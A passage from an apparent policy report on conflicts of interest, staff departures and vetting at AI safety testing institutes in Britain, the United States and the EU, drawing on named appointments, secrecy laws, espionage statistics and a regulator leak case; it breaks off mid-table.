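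Depending on the case, DSIT could therefore tell an evaluator to sell every AI share, or only to stay away from tests of one company. The code doesn't say how long a former OpenAI employee must avoid OpenAI's models, so managers have to decide. The public has little chance to judge their choices, because departments don't publish most declarations by ordinary staff.

British departments can take secondees from outside the civil service for up to two years without open competition. AISI does not say which employers its secondees come from. If one came from an AI company, the secondment agreement would have to settle what that person may see and who pays them.

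The European Commission takes its "seconded national experts" mainly from national governments, so this route is less likely to bring company employees into the EU AI Office. Permanent Commission officials must report any personal interest that could impair their independence, and they may not hold interests large enough to do so in companies under the Commission's authority. This fixed limit on what officials may own is closer to the American approach than to the British one.

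Japanese employers commonly post staff to another organisation for a few years and then take them back, a practice known as *shukkō*. Akiko Murakami, the first head of Japan's institute, came from the insurer Sompo Japan, where she was chief data officer. An insurer buys AI systems and does not build frontier models, so it has less use for a developer's secrets than a competitor would. A posting from a Japanese company that builds its own models would carry more risk.

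### Ian Hogarth's investments

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was AISI's first chair. He had led its predecessor taskforce since June 2023, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed that November that he would stay on. In it, the government promised that the new body would stop developers "marking their own homework". Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, reportedly including Anthropic. The promise would have been hard to believe if the chair owned part of a developer.

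According to reports of his appointment, Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models (the large general-purpose models that AISI tests) or tools for making them safer. This removed the most direct conflict, but a venture investor also has stakes in companies that build products on top of those models. If AISI's findings delayed a launch, some of these start-ups would suffer and others might benefit. The effect on their investors would be smaller and harder to predict than the effect on a developer's shareholders, so it was reasonable to focus on holdings in the developers.

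Hogarth's taskforce also had an external advisory board, which went on to advise the new institute. The government described its members as "industry heavyweights from national security to computer science". They had less influence than the chair, but any who saw confidential results would have needed similar checks on their investments.

### Jade Leung's two jobs

Jade Leung worked on AI governance at OpenAI before joining the British institute, where she became chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she would split her time between Number 10 and the institute, reporting directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

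Her past employment is a smaller concern than any OpenAI shares she may still hold. She had left the company more than a year earlier, so even the American one-year rule would no longer have applied, but former employees can keep shares for years. The announcement does not mention OpenAI or any declared interests. This is weak evidence that she had none, because a declaration to her department need not be public.

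Leung's two jobs are harder to reconcile. As adviser, she was to help Britain benefit from AI and support the government's plans for economic growth. The government wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and had signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI the month before. At AISI, she helped lead the team that looks for faults in the same companies' models. Selling shares would not help with this conflict, because it comes from the duties of the two jobs.

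The arrangement also puts developers' secrets at risk. If the Prime Minister's adviser knows from AISI that a company's next model has a serious weakness, she would find it hard to ignore that when ministers ask her how to deal with the company. But the Prime Minister also gets advice from someone who understands the technology and the results, which may be why the government chose her. A written rule on which results she could use in her other job would reduce the risk, and developers would have good reason to ask for one.

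### Collin Burns and the CAISI directorship

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was briefly the choice to lead CAISI in April 2026. MeriTalk, citing his LinkedIn profile, reported that he had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. It also relayed a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed him out after four days.

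The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The accounts agree that the department chose Burns and replaced him within days, but they differ on whether he had properly started and why the department replaced him.

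The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The company had told the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government was not entirely consistent, since the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites.

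There was a good conflict-of-interest argument against Burns. He had come almost directly from Anthropic, so the one-year rule would have barred him from working on its models unless the department authorised it. Anthropic had just limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities, which made it the sort of model CAISI exists to assess. Being excluded from staff discussions of it would have made him a weak director. If he still held Anthropic shares, he might also have had to stay out of some tests of its competitors.

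But neither MeriTalk nor Mitchell mentions shares, recusal or a waiver. If the Post's account is right, the problem was that he had worked for a company the administration was fighting. Officials also learned very late about a job listed on a public profile, which suggests that the checks on a candidate for the center's top post were weak.

Other people with company ties fared better. In 2024 the Biden administration made Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, head of AI safety at the American institute, although he had left the company about three years earlier. Sacks kept his investments under waivers. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on emerging technology, took a job at OpenAI two months after Burns's removal. An AI researcher thinking of joining CAISI could reasonably conclude that politics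 matters more than the ethics rules.

### CAISI's leadership after Burns

Chris Fall, whom the department chose as the replacement, had not recently worked at an AI developer. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned after three months. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no further details about why he left.

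A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement, as quoted by MeriTalk, praised the "scientific leadership" he would bring but did not say the appointment was temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of CAISI. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University before joining NIST, according to NIST (2026). The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none on 8 November, when Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) appeared.

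Since Burns, the center has had leaders from a non-profit and a university. This avoids a conflict with any one developer, but Raman also has to run the rest of NIST. The White House has gained influence over the center. CNA relays a report that, about six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it. Three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross under the planned move to the White House.

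Conflict rules for CAISI's own staff therefore cover only part of the problem. ProPublica counted more than 320 Trump appointees, including their spouses, with financial ties to Alphabet, whose models CAISI tests. Most presumably never see a test result. But as more officials outside the center gain a say in its work, their investments matter as much as the evaluators'.

### Should institutes hire from AI companies?

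The main argument for hiring from companies is that the skills are scarce. Few people have trained a frontier model or designed the filters that protect one, and most of them have worked for a developer. Someone who has built a safeguard knows where engineers cut corners under deadline pressure and is harder to fool when a company calls a weakness trivial. Companies may also cooperate more readily with evaluators who understand their systems. The Associated Press points out that Sacks's background was in technology investment, not in testing models. Avoiding people from AI laboratories therefore does not guarantee independence, and it can reduce expertise.

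Geoffrey Irving, one of AISI's leading scientists, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining. If AISI excluded everyone with such experience, it would have to train its own experts while models improved every few months. Recruits also give up a great deal of money to join, which is some evidence of commitment.

One argument against hiring from AI companies is that it can damage trust even when the staff are honest. Companies give institutes access voluntarily, so OpenAI could share less if it believed that a former Anthropic employee would read its safeguard documents and later return to Anthropic. The public might also doubt a favourable report on a company's model if former colleagues of its builders wrote it. It is hard to know how often such doubts would be justified, because outsiders cannot compare how former employees and other staff judge the same model.

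Restrictions can also keep an institute from using the expertise it hired someone for. An institute should keep a recruit from Anthropic away from Anthropic's models for a while to avoid favouritism, and away from competitors' models to protect their secrets in case the recruit returns to Anthropic. Applying both rules in full would leave the recruit very little to test, especially at an institute as small as CAISI.

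An institute can reduce this problem by treating the two risks differently. Favouritism affects particular decisions, so a recruit could spend the first year working on methods and other companies' models while a colleague signs off any result about the old employer. The risk to secrets lasts longer, and barring recruits from every competitor's model would defeat the purpose of hiring them. The institute could instead give them only the documents each test requires and rely on duties that continue after they leave. Secondees need stricter limits because they have already agreed to return to their company. The only sensible choice is to keep them away from competitors' unreleased models, as the Defense Department's rules would, and an institute that needs their help with those models should hire them outright.

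## What limits staff who leave for an AI company or a foreign employer?

Most rules for departing officials are lobbying rules that limit how they can use old contacts to help a new employer. At testing institutes, a former evaluator may also know secrets of the new employer's competitors, and can use them without contacting the government. Secrecy laws cover some of that knowledge, but what they cover differs between Britain, the United States and the EU.

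### Departures on the public record

The clearest case of a move from an institute to a developer is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute that became CAISI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she oversaw its agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and left in February 2025. She is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to *Elizabeth Kelly*, a profile by Concordia, a non-profit that organises policy conferences. Neither source suggests that she did anything improper. It is unclear where the more recent CAISI leaders Chris Fall and Collin Burns went, since MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* gives no new employer for either.

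AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He plans to start a non-profit for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and will stay on as an adviser to AISI. The institute will have to decide what information he may still access while he runs his own organisation in another country.

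AISI's parent department, DSIT, publishes its decisions on senior officials who need permission to take a new job. The DSIT list for 2025 names six people, and the DSIT (2026) list, which runs to March, names four more. Two of the ten joined Anthropic and one joined Nscale, a company that builds data centres for AI.

| Person | Government post | Left | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US institute | February 2025 | Anthropic |
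| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, AISI | Announced in 2026 | His own non-profit |
| Daisy McGregor | Deputy director for international AI policy, DSIT | 28 February 2025 | Anthropic's external affairs team, from 18 March 2025 |
| Imran Shafi | Director for AI opportunities and policy, DSIT | 1 June 2025 | Nscale |
| James Lowe | Head of AI engineering, DSIT | 1 December 2025 | Anthropic's technical staff, from 2 December 2025 |

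The DSIT lists do not identify any of the ten as AISI staff. This is some evidence that no senior AISI official joined a developer in those 15 months, because AISI deals with all the main developers and such a person would normally have had to apply. The lists are not evidence about ordinary evaluators, because the department does not publish their applications. The United States has no comparable public list, so nobody outside the two governments can count the staff who leave.

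Several people who helped create AISI but never worked there as evaluators have also gone to Anthropic. Rishi Sunak became a paid senior adviser, according to the *Advice Letter* from ACOBA, the committee that advised on such moves. Another ACOBA letter covers his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, who joined Anthropic's external affairs team. Matt Clifford, who helped build the taskforce that became AISI, resigned as chair of the research funding agency ARIA over his job at Anthropic. Nobody has alleged he did anything improper, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

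None of these people joined a foreign government, but the most common move in the table is to Anthropic, which for Britain is a foreign employer under another country's laws.

More departures are likely because the institutes hire many people for fixed terms. For example, the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing as a 24-month appointment notified in April 2025.

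### Who needs permission to leave in Britain?

British civil servants may need approval before they take an outside job. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply to both permanent and fixed-term staff, and to jobs in Britain and abroad. A foreign engineer on a two-year AISI contract therefore has to follow them.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until it closed on 13 October 2025. The government said in *ACOBA's closure* (2025) that the Civil Service Commission would take over applications from officials. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over those from ministers.

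| Grade | How long the rules last | When a leaver must apply | Who decides | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretary | 2 years | For any job | Prime Minister, on the Commission's advice | At least 3 months as standard |
| Director general (SCS3) | 2 years | For any job | Prime Minister, on the Commission's advice | Case by case |
| Director or deputy director (SCS2 and SCS1) | 2 years | If a trigger applies | The department | Case by case |
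| Everyone below | Normally 1 year | If a trigger applies | The department | Case by case |

DSIT therefore decides applications from nearly all of AISI's staff. The Civil Service Commission can now audit how departments handle applications from lower grades, according to its *Advising on exits* (2026), but it does not decide them.

Two of the seven triggers would cover most evaluators who join a developer. One is having had any official dealings with the new employer in their last two years of service. The other is having had access, at any point in their career, to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors. Staff who meet either trigger must not accept or announce the job until the department has decided.

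The department can approve the move, forbid certain kinds of work, impose a waiting period or advise that the job is unsuitable. According to Cabinet Office guidance, conditions and delays cannot always deal with exposure to commercially sensitive information. The guidance also treats a return to a former profession as reducing the risk, which makes sense when the worry is that someone got the job through government contacts. But for an evaluator who came from an AI company, returning to the industry increases the risk, because a competitor's secrets are most useful there.

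Waiting periods appear to be uncommon for staff below the most senior levels. The Civil Service Commission's review of the rules describes them as a condition for "certain senior cases". DSIT told Daisy McGregor not to engage with the UK government for three months and limited her lobbying for a year, though it let her work on the government's cooperation agreement with Anthropic. James Lowe started at Anthropic the day after he left. His published conditions banned him from using privileged information but set no waiting period or limit on lobbying. Neither is known to have handled AISI's tests, so DSIT might treat an evaluator more strictly.

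Enforcement of the Business Appointment Rules is weak. The Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, can publish breaches, but this would embarrass a software engineer less than a former permanent secretary. In July 2026 the Commission called for stronger rules, and *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted the government to consider penalties.

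### British secrecy offences

Former officials must keep privileged information confidential indefinitely. Breaching that duty can lead to a civil claim, and the developer whose secret they disclosed could also sue. A breach is a crime only in narrower circumstances.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to current and former officials whether or not they have signed anything. It covers unauthorised disclosures about security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. In most of these areas, prosecutors must show that an ordinary official's disclosure caused damage or was likely to. The Act has no public interest defence, so an evaluator who told a journalist about a dangerous result could not avoid conviction by arguing that the public needed to know.

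A developer's release date or filter design would not normally fall into any of these areas. But the part on crime includes information whose disclosure is likely to result in an offence, so a working method for getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax could be covered even if the government had never classified it. Prosecutors do not appear to have tried this argument.

The Act also has a gap for foreign staff. It applies abroad to British citizens and serving officials, so it seems not to cover an American evaluator who resigns, returns to California and discloses information there.

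The National Security Act 2023 made it an offence to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authority, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The Act defines a trade secret as information that specialists in the field do not generally know, that is commercially valuable for that reason, and that its owner could reasonably be expected to protect. Jailbreaks, test results and safeguard designs could meet that definition.

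But the offence requires a link to a foreign power, meaning a foreign government or a body that acts for one, so an evaluator who gives Anthropic's secrets to OpenAI does not commit it. Where a foreign state is involved, British prosecutors need only show that the person ought reasonably to have known of the link. That test is easier to meet than the American one, under which the espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed.

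None of this bans a former evaluator from working for a foreign government. The Business Appointment Rules apply to that job as they do to any other. Since July 2025, people who carry out activities in Britain at the direction of Russia or Iran have had to register them, but this requirement mostly wouldn't cover a former evaluator who moves abroad and works there.

### The United States

Federal employees can join any private company, as FedScoop's *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump’s DHS* explains, but there are limits on what they can do there. No agency has to approve an ordinary employee's new job, so a CAISI evaluator could leave on a Friday and start at an AI developer on Monday.

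The main statute for CAISI staff, who are federal employees, is section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. It permanently bans former employees from contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence it about a particular matter involving specific parties, if they worked on that matter personally and substantially. CAISI's tests of a named company's model would probably count as such a matter. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their official responsibility during their last year of service. For one year, senior officials also may not try to influence their former agency on any matter.

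The institute's agreement with Anthropic, for example, was probably a particular matter on which Kelly had worked, so she could not lobby the government about it for Anthropic, her new employer. She could still advise colleagues there about it in private, because section 207 mostly regulates contact with the government. Communications that only provide scientific or technical information are also exempt if they follow the agency's procedures. This lets a former evaluator explain a new model to CAISI, which may be useful to both sides.

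A separate rule bars staff who worked on awarding a contract worth over $10 million from taking pay from the contractor for one year afterward. It should rarely matter at CAISI, which does not buy developers' models.

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the same title, makes it a crime for federal staff to disclose confidential business information they learned at work. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The act covers anyone who discloses the information while "being an officer or employee" of the United States. Read literally, it applies to an evaluator who discloses such information to her next employer during her notice period, but not to one who waits until she has left.

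After that, the government would have to rely on the law against stealing trade secrets, which applies to everyone and under which Ding was convicted on seven counts. Prosecutors must show that the information was a trade secret and that the person meant to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing this would injure the owner. Staff with a TS/SCI clearance, such as CAISI's lead biologist, also sign lifelong secrecy agreements, but these protect only classified information, and most of what developers share is not classified.

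In 2022, after some former intelligence staff had helped the United Arab Emirates hack into people's devices, Congress restricted the work that former staff can do for foreign governments. For 30 months after leaving, people who held designated intelligence posts cannot do national security, intelligence or military work for a foreign government or an entity it controls or funds. An amendment made the ban permanent for a few countries, including China and Russia.

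The ban on foreign government jobs does not cover CAISI's own staff, because the Commerce Department is not part of the intelligence community. It would still cover someone on loan to CAISI from the National Security Agency who had held a designated post at the agency. A CAISI biologist may know as much about weapons programmes as that colleague, but the ban would not stop the biologist from taking a foreign government job. Section 207 also limits work for foreign governments, but only for senior officials, for one year, and only where the aim is to influence an American decision. Export controls would apply to any controlled technology the biologist passed on, whatever the job.

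### The EU

Officials of the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, must report new jobs for longer than most British civil servants. Under Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations, former officials of any grade must tell the Commission if they plan to take up any occupation within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can forbid it or set conditions. If it doesn't reply within 30 working days, the job is considered approved. Senior officials normally may not lobby their former colleagues for 12 months after leaving.

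Similar rules apply to temporary and contract staff, who include many of the AI Office's technical specialists. Members of its scientific panel are not officials, so their duties come from the AI Act and their own terms of appointment.

The EU's secrecy rules fit the testing institutes' problem more closely than the British or American ones. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids staff, even after they leave, from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, "in particular information about undertakings" (meaning businesses). The AI Act also requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets and source code. But the Commission's own penalties are mainly disciplinary. It can cut a former official's pension, which would do little to deter an engineer who spent two years there, and criminal prosecution depends on national law.

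### An evaluator joins a competitor

Suppose a mid-grade evaluator has spent three weeks testing an unreleased model from company A. She knows its approximate launch date, one jailbreak that still works, and a filter design idea from A's confidential papers. She copies no files. Company B, a direct competitor, offers her a job that starts next month.

| System | Can it stop her from taking the job? | What must she not do at B? | What does it miss? |
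|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (AISI) | Yes. She must apply, and DSIT can delay the job or advise against it | Use or disclose privileged information | Private use of what she remembers; a move without applying may bring no penalty |
| United States (CAISI) | No | Lobby the government about her tests of A, or knowingly pass on A's trade secrets | Nobody reviews the job, and the Trade Secrets Act may no longer apply |
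| EU (AI Office) | Yes. She must report it, and the Commission can forbid it | Disclose A's confidential information | Private use of what she remembers; the penalties hardly affect short-term staff |

An employee leaving for an AI company, B, might not get an answer in time from the EU, which has 30 working days, or about six weeks, to decide. In Britain she could not sign B's contract until DSIT had decided. DSIT might let her take the job if she does no work on B's safeguards for a year, and it would have to tell B about that condition. This is the most useful of the published options because B then shares responsibility for keeping her away from the sensitive work. But DSIT can't monitor her work at B, so it would have to rely on her and B's managers to follow the condition.

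A's release date is the easiest secret for her to misuse. If she mentioned it over lunch, B could bring its own launch forward. That would look like an ordinary business decision, and A would probably never learn the real reason for it.

The jailbreak is more complicated. If she tries it on B's model and it works, B will fix the weakness and its customers will be safer. A loses little unless someone at B uses the method to embarrass A. The British duty not to use privileged information would still forbid her from trying it, but she may find it hard to justify leaving a fault in B's model that she knows how to find.

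The idea for a filter is the hardest to control, because it merges with her general skill. The Cabinet Office tells leavers that they may use their skills and experience but not privileged information. An engineer who has seen one filter design fail will avoid it in future. She may not remember where she learned this, or may believe that she would have worked it out anyway. B's other engineers could also have had the idea independently. A court would need evidence of where the idea came from, and here there is no file to compare with A's papers. By contrast, a former inspector at the American audit regulator who took confidential inspection plans to KPMG brought documents, which investigators could find.

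None of the three systems routinely checks what former staff do at their new employers, so the rules offer little protection against someone who intends to use what she knows. They can still keep an honest person out of situations where she would struggle to separate the two kinds of knowledge.

### Would longer waiting periods help?

A waiting period works without anyone having to detect a leak, because many secrets lose their value over time. Three months would be enough for most launch dates and individual jailbreak prompts. The filter idea and the methods behind a whole class of jailbreaks could stay useful for a year or more, and knowledge of biological weapons for much longer.

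Longer waits could make it harder to recruit technical staff, whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's most critical asset. A year away from frontier research would cost evaluators income and leave their skills out of date, so some would decide not to join.

The best available evidence on this trade-off comes from another American agency, the Federal Trade Commission, which in September 2026 abolished a rule requiring former staff to get clearance before working on certain matters. In *Rules of Practice* (2026), the FTC argued that the rule had "chilled" its ability to recruit economists and technologists, who did not face similar limits at other agencies. It added that the rule duplicated other laws and might protect former staff from prosecution, since agency approval could give them a defence.

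This supports the concern about recruitment but does not settle it, because the agency was justifying a decision it had already made and had other reasons for making. Its rule also required approval for particular matters rather than stopping people from working. The comparison with other agencies may matter most for the institutes, because a technologist who can work at any of several public bodies will notice which one has the strictest exit terms. If CAISI alone introduced a waiting period, it might lose candidates to other parts of the government, whereas AISI already works under rules that cover the whole British civil service.

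Paying leavers while they wait to start a new job would remove much of the cost to them. The British rules already let departments compensate people who have to wait, after consulting the Cabinet Office, although departments should first try to find them other work. Three months' pay for an evaluator on AISI's top salary of £145,000 is about £36,000. If 20 such people left in a year, the total would be about £725,000, or roughly 1% of AISI's annual funding.

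An institute could shorten the wait further by starting it before the person leaves. An evaluator who gives notice, or says she is talking to a developer, could move immediately to work on published models or methods, so that her knowledge of unreleased ones is already going out of date by her last day. Staff would have to admit early that they are looking for another job, which they are more likely to do if they know the institute will keep paying them.

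A short paid wait seems worthwhile for evaluators who join a competitor of a company they have recently tested. A year-long wait for all departing staff seems excessive, because it would drive away recruits and the extra time would protect only the smaller number of secrets that stay sensitive for that long. The institute can protect those secrets better by limiting who learns them.

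## How well does vetting work in other sensitive organisations?

AISI and CAISI are only about three years old, so neither has a record that could show whether its checks work. Some older organisations do, and although none does the same work as a testing institute, each has faced one of its problems. American researchers have data on people who spied from 1947 onwards. Staff at two American financial regulators have leaked secrets to firms they inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has for decades sent inspectors of many nationalities into other countries' nuclear plants.

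### Americans who spied

The most detailed data come from PERSEREC, a personnel security research centre that the Pentagon founded in 1986, a year after the FBI arrested John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) analysed 209 cases from PERSEREC's database. Courts had convicted most of these people of espionage or a related offence, and the rest include some who defected or killed themselves before trial. The table adds up her figures by the period in which each person began spying.

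| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 |
| Held no clearance | 12 | 21 | 29 | 62 |
| Clearance unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Only or main motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Only or main motive: divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Only or main motive: disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
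| Only or main motive: something else | 11 | 9 | 8 | 28 |
| Caught before passing anything on | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |

The government had cleared about two-thirds of these people before they began. The proportion fell from 75% in the earliest period to 55% in the latest, partly because prosecutors now treat more kinds of conduct as espionage, including breaches of export controls, and some of these do not require access to secrets.

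Of the 62 people without a clearance, 21 got classified material from an accomplice with current access, ten relied on their memory of secrets they had once handled, and two had set documents aside before they lost access. Robert Hoffman, who had worked on submarine surveillance, retired from the US Navy in 2011 after 20 years. The FBI sent him a letter that appeared to come from a Russian, and he agreed to help. He wrote down secrets from memory and left them on thumb drives in a hollow tree, and a court sentenced him to 30 years in prison. So prosecutors can convict someone who takes away only what they remember, though in this case the FBI had arranged the exchange and collected the drives itself.

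#### Did they turn before or after vetting?

All 138 spies who held a clearance began spying after they received it. A few may already have intended to spy when they applied, and there is no exact count of how many formed the intention later. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947–2001*, looked at 150 cases and concluded that very few people seek access to secrets in order to spy. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, similarly argues that an organisation more often hires someone trustworthy whose circumstances later change. Martin and Mercer describe the same pattern for insiders in general.

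There are exceptions, and vetting has missed some of them. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers in the late 1970s and told him to look for work that would give him access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst with a Secret and later a Top Secret clearance. He and his wife spied for Cuba for 30 years before the FBI arrested them in 2009. The Washington Times (2008), covering an earlier edition of the PERSEREC research, reported that nine of the 11 most recent spies had held clearances. Three of the nine had hidden parts of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied.

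Checks on people who already have a clearance have a mixed record. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six people who passed a new screening while spying. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at a US military command in Hawaii, had to report his contacts with foreigners, but he changed his Chinese lover's name on the forms so that it looked like a man's. AISI staff with clearances could evade reporting duties in the same way. But a routine polygraph in 1995 helped catch Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who had begun selling secrets to Russia the year before. He did not pass, so investigators looked into his travel and finances, and they arrested him in 1996.

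Surveillance and tip-offs account for about three-fifths of cases where the method of detection is public. Herbig and Wiskoff recommend spending more effort on people who already have access than on new applicants.

#### What motivated them

Money was the only or main motive for nearly half of the 209 people. Divided loyalties, meaning a stronger commitment to another country or cause, came second, though the two motives have been almost equally common since 1990. Coercion, such as blackmail, was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began spying before 1980. The low number could mean that vetting interviews work, or that spies seldom need to be forced.

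Money's importance as a motive supports the use of credit checks in Britain's SC and DV. But Heuer, in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, an older US government training text, warns that people who appear to spy for money often have emotional needs that matter more to them. He says a serious betrayal normally requires an opportunity, a motive, a way to overcome one's scruples and a trigger. A quarter of the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied had gone through a crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began spying, and checks at hiring cannot detect crises that happen later.

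Foreign ties particularly increase the risk of recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. Herbig and Wiskoff found that such services had recruited about two-fifths of the spies with foreign attachments, such as relatives or business connections abroad, but only 6% of the others. Fischer, in *Espionage by the Numbers*, found that 39% of 148 offenders had foreign relatives, well above the share among cleared staff. In most cases, though, the relative played no part in the recruitment and came from a friendly country. Herbig also found that most spies volunteered. Of the 207 whose route into espionage is known, 120 offered their services and a foreign intelligence service recruited 57. The studies cover only American citizens, so they provide no direct evidence on the foreign nationals AISI employs.

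#### The limits of the data

Herbig counts only known cases in published sources and says there are undoubtedly others. The numbers also depend on what the government chose to prosecute. Herbig and Wiskoff say a change in prosecution policy and new laws help explain why three times as many cases became public in the 1980s.

Herbig may be too optimistic in taking encouragement from the fact that fewer spies now last five years or more. The data end in 2015, and a skilled spy who began in 2008 could easily have still been undetected then. Marta Velazquez began working for Cuba in 1983, and the American public learned of it only in 2013.

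A bigger problem is that the database leaves out everyone vetting turned away, so the studies can show how vetting fails but not how often it succeeds. Several million Americans hold clearances, and the 138 known cases in almost 70 years may mean that the system works well, that betrayal is rare anyway, or that many spies remain undiscovered.

Most spies needed a buyer, usually a foreign government, whereas an AI evaluator can profit from what she knows by taking a legal, well-paid job. The codes that Walker sold did no damage until another country used them, but an evaluator could do harm without passing anything on. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that a powerful unreleased model is both something to steal and a tool that increases the damage an insider can do. The paper is about developers' own staff, but an evaluator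 with a version that has no safeguards is in a similar position.

### Why stricter screening is not always better

Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known spies had shown at least one of the warning signs in the American guidelines for granting clearances, such as money problems or heavy drinking. But many people with clearances have the same problems and very few of them spy, so the signs cannot predict espionage on their own.

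An example shows why. The numbers are invented, because nobody has published error rates for any level of British or American vetting.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a testing institute and one of them is a real risk. A vetting check that catches half of such people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag about 20 honest applicants and have a 50% chance of catching the dangerous one. Across many such groups, about 40 of every 41 people flagged would be honest, and about 2.4% would be real risks.

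The table compares this check with a more lenient one and a stricter one. The strict check flags anyone with a warning sign. Its figures are based on the 80% from the espionage research and the assumption that a fifth of honest applicants also have such a sign.

| Check | Real risks caught | Honest people flagged, per 1,000 applicants | Share of flagged people who are real risks |
|---|---|---|---|
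| Lenient | 30% | 5 | 5.7% |
| Original example | 50% | 20 | 2.4% |
| Strict | 80% | 200 | 0.4% |

The strict check misses fewer dangerous people, but the trade-off is poor. Compared with the original check, it flags 180 more honest applicants and catches, on average, 0.3 more dangerous people, which is 600 honest people flagged for each additional dangerous person caught. A large employer with many suitable applicants might accept that, but AISI would find it much harder because its pool of candidates is small.

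The original check is still useful, because it cuts the rate of dangerous people from one in 1,000 applicants to roughly one in 2,000 of those who pass. But an institute should not reject everyone the check flags. Suppose it interviews them all, which takes around 20 interviews per 1,000 applicants, and the interviews clear 90% of the honest people but also, by mistake, 10% of the dangerous ones. On average, two honest people and 0.45 dangerous ones would remain uncleared, so the share who are dangerous would rise from 2.4% to about 18%. British officials, who have no list of automatic failures, already work somewhat like this.

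The right level of strictness also depends on the post. If a foreign intelligence service were targeting one team, so that ten in every 1,000 applicants were real risks, the original check would flag five of them along with about 20 honest people, so one flag in five would be correct. It makes sense to reserve the deepest vetting for the posts that outsiders are most likely to target.

All of this assumes that insiders are already dangerous when they apply. If three out of four become dangerous after joining, a check that catches half of the rest would stop only one insider in eight.

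### The audit inspectors and KPMG

Staff at a testing institute may be more tempted by the companies they test than by a foreign government. Financial regulators have more experience with this problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects American audit firms by examining some of each firm's audits, and it keeps its selection secret until shortly before the inspection. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had done badly in these inspections for several years.

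Brian Sweet left the PCAOB for KPMG in 2015. SEC Actions' *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules* reports that he then asked a former colleague, Cynthia Holder, for notes he had made at the board, and that she supplied them along with other information. Holder was also seeking a job at KPMG, so she formally withdrew from the board's work on the firm. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports prosecutors' claim that she was giving the firm confidential details of pending inspections before she left the board.

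KPMG hired Holder in August 2015. Another PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, later began giving her information after he learned he would not be promoted. KPMG thereby obtained lists of the audits the board was going to inspect. A firm with such a list can review those audits and fix problems before the inspectors arrive. The scheme ended in 2017, when a KPMG partner raised concerns and the firm reported the leak.

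Prosecutors charged six people, and all six were convicted or pleaded guilty. The courts later undid every one of these results.

| Defendant | Position | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
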